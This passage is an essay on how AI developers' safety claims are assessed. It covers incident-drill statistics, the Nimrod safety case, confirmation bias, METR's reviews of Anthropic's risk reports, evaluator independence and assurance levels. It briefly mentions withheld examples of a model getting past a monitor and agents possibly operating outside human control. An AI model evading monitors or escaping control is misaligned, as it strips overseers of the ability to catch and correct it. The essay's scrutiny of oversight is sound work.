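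One successful drill is weak evidence of how often the team would succeed. After one success, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate extends up to 95 per cent, and after ten in a row, up to 26 per cent. The developer would need 59 successes without a failure to show that the rate is below 5 per cent, and its staff or systems would probably change before it could hold that many full drills. The developer could test single steps much more often, such as whether the person on call answers the phone at night.

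A failed drill can be better evidence than a successful one. If the team took two hours in an April drill because nobody had the right password, and 20 minutes in an unannounced drill in June, an assessor learns that the company looks for problems like this and fixes them. After a single successful drill, the assessor can't tell whether the team was good or the scenario was easy.

Most developers could honestly make only a narrow claim, such as "in June 2026 the night team cut off a model's network access in 20 minutes, in a scenario they had not seen before". That is useful to know, but it is much weaker than the claim that serious incidents will be contained.

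### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aerospace company BAE Systems had drawn up the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated the accident, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had become a paper exercise. Because the Nimrod had flown successfully for some thirty years, those involved widely assumed it was safe and treated the safety case as a way to document that belief.

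BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards in the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The existence of a safety case would have reassured anyone who checked nothing else. Counting the unresolved hazards would have shown them that much of the argument was missing, and it takes far less expertise than working out whether leaking fuel can reach a hot pipe.

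Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that people would think about risks instead of assuming safety.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson raises the more basic objection that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, because they would then look for different evidence.

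Defenders of safety cases can reply that confirmation bias affects any method, and that a written argument makes it easier for critics to find the weak step. Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. It is meant to reduce the bias by requiring writers to search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. This should help, but writers may still list mostly the doubts they can answer. At an AI developer, the people who write the safety case may also hold shares that gain value when the model is released.

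It matters who looks for defeaters in a safety case. A separate team that gets credit for each serious one it finds has a reason to keep looking after the writers are satisfied. Nimrod's safety case was let through by readers outside BAE Systems, including an independent adviser, so outside readers aren't enough unless they have the time and motive to read critically.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

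*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. The review, published in October 2026 by three researchers at METR, gave the public an unusual chance to see how a company's safety argument looked to people with access to the private version.

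The reviewers based their review solely on the internal version of the August report, and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers didn't change any conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

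The reviewers relied mostly on an inability argument and found the control and alignment arguments much weaker. Most of Anthropic's eight claims, however, concern whether its models are misaligned or whether its safeguards would limit the harm. An investor who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this difference. An inability argument weakens with each more capable model, so the reviewers' main reason for thinking the risk low in July 2026 may not hold a year later.

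The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's claims that safeguards would probably limit the harm from a misaligned model depend partly on that monitoring. Someone who read only the public version, however closely, would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

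This is one review of one part of one company's report, so we can't tell how often private evidence is worse than public evidence. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the examples. A detailed account of how a model got past a monitor could help someone else do the same, so a responsible company might remove it from a public report but leave in the monitor's successes. For that reason, we might expect private evidence to be worse in general. METR's review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, published the same month, also found gaps.

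For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw drafts of the report with and without redactions, and agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. METR (2026) then agreed that the risk of sabotage by a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. For this second review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of the report.

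A reviewer can accept a developer's conclusion but reject the argument for it, as METR (2026) did when it reviewed a February 2026 report by Anthropic. Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the wording of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because its own tests and other later evidence indicated that the model couldn't do such research in key fields.

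METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers the same subject in the August report. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in all five reviews. This alone is only modest evidence that the conclusions were right, since an overly friendly reviewer would also have agreed each time. METR's criticisms are more informative, because such a reviewer would have had little reason to publish them, but they concern the risk from particular models more than the company's culture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. Someone could accept every finding in METR's reviews and still think the culture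 is better or worse than he does.

### Time, access and independence

A thorough review takes a lot of work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes one in which the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The review took at least 27 person-weeks and addressed only how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Doing the same at ten developers twice a year would occupy about a dozen people full time, and covering other questions would require more.

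Shorter reviews can cover more companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating outside human control. All four companies took part. The assessment covered one month, so it could easily miss a problem that appears only when a company is rushing to release a model.

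The company also decides what outsiders may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the result of the eleven weeks' work, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

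That right is valuable, since without it readers might have assumed they were seeing the best evidence. But they still can't check METR's interpretation. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though according to Bot Mutiny, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different estimate.

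Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She works at METR but was giving her own views. She thinks AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify, so investigators should concentrate on producing evidence. Publishing it would let competitors copy good practices, let scientists outside the industry form their own judgements, and make it easier to tell a demanding evaluator from a lenient one. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks later, fell well short of this ideal because of its redactions.

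Campos and colleagues want developers to promise not to interfere with or suppress what outside testers find. Anthropic's veto over the October review was incompatible with such a promise. The company didn't use the veto, but reviewers who want to publish may soften a sentence in advance to avoid one. METR expected different terms for later reviews.

Those terms are an improvement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. It also set out what Anthropic looks for in evaluators, including expertise and independence, and said that they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

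Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR does not qualify as independent. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

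METR took no payment from Anthropic for the eleven-week assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, so it lacked the financial motive that corrupted the pollution auditors in Gujarat. Its criticisms in October also count against the idea that friendship keeps it quiet. Gyges' point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish a criticism but can't stop a release or make Anthropic hand over a document. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but those supervisors are backed by a government.

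(Anthropic's report also includes a review by Claude, its own model. This may be a good way to find gaps in the reasoning, but it can hardly count as evidence that Claude is trustworthy.)

### Levels of assurance

"Independently reviewed" can mean that someone read one document or that a team spent months inside the company. Two proposals from 2026 would grade the review itself so that readers could tell the difference.

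*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four AI Assurance Levels, and auditors are more confident in their conclusions at each higher level. At the first level, auditors typically spend a few weeks on one system. They can run several versions of the model and see a limited amount of non-public information about it. The second level takes at least months. Auditors get partial access to the inner workings of key systems, read internal documents such as unredacted safety cases, interview staff in several departments and carry out some continuous monitoring. They also examine the company's practices more broadly, so much of the evidence about the organisation is not available to them until this level.

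By this standard, METR's October review gave less than the first level of assurance, because the reviewers worked from a report and did not test the models for the review. The eleven-week assessment matched the second level in its length and use of interviews, but it examined the pace of research, so it wasn't an audit of safety practices. A reader who knew only that METR had reviewed Anthropic in both cases could not tell how much the two reviews differed.

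*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes rating each stage of an AI system's life cycle on a four-level scale and giving the system as a whole the lowest rating that any stage receives. The lowest level means that the assessors didn't get enough access to judge. The second means that they had enough access and found that the system fell below what the industry normally expects. The third is for systems that meet basic expectations, and the fourth is for those that follow best practice.

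Under these rules, a company with a bad practice gets a better rating for revealing it than for refusing access. Ratings based on public documents usually give such a company little reason to reveal anything, since a gap in the evidence lowers its rating no more than a bad practice would. But a single item the assessors can't rate puts the whole system in the lowest category, so a company that withheld one file gets the same overall rating as one that refused all access. Buyers would need the ratings for each stage to tell the two apart.
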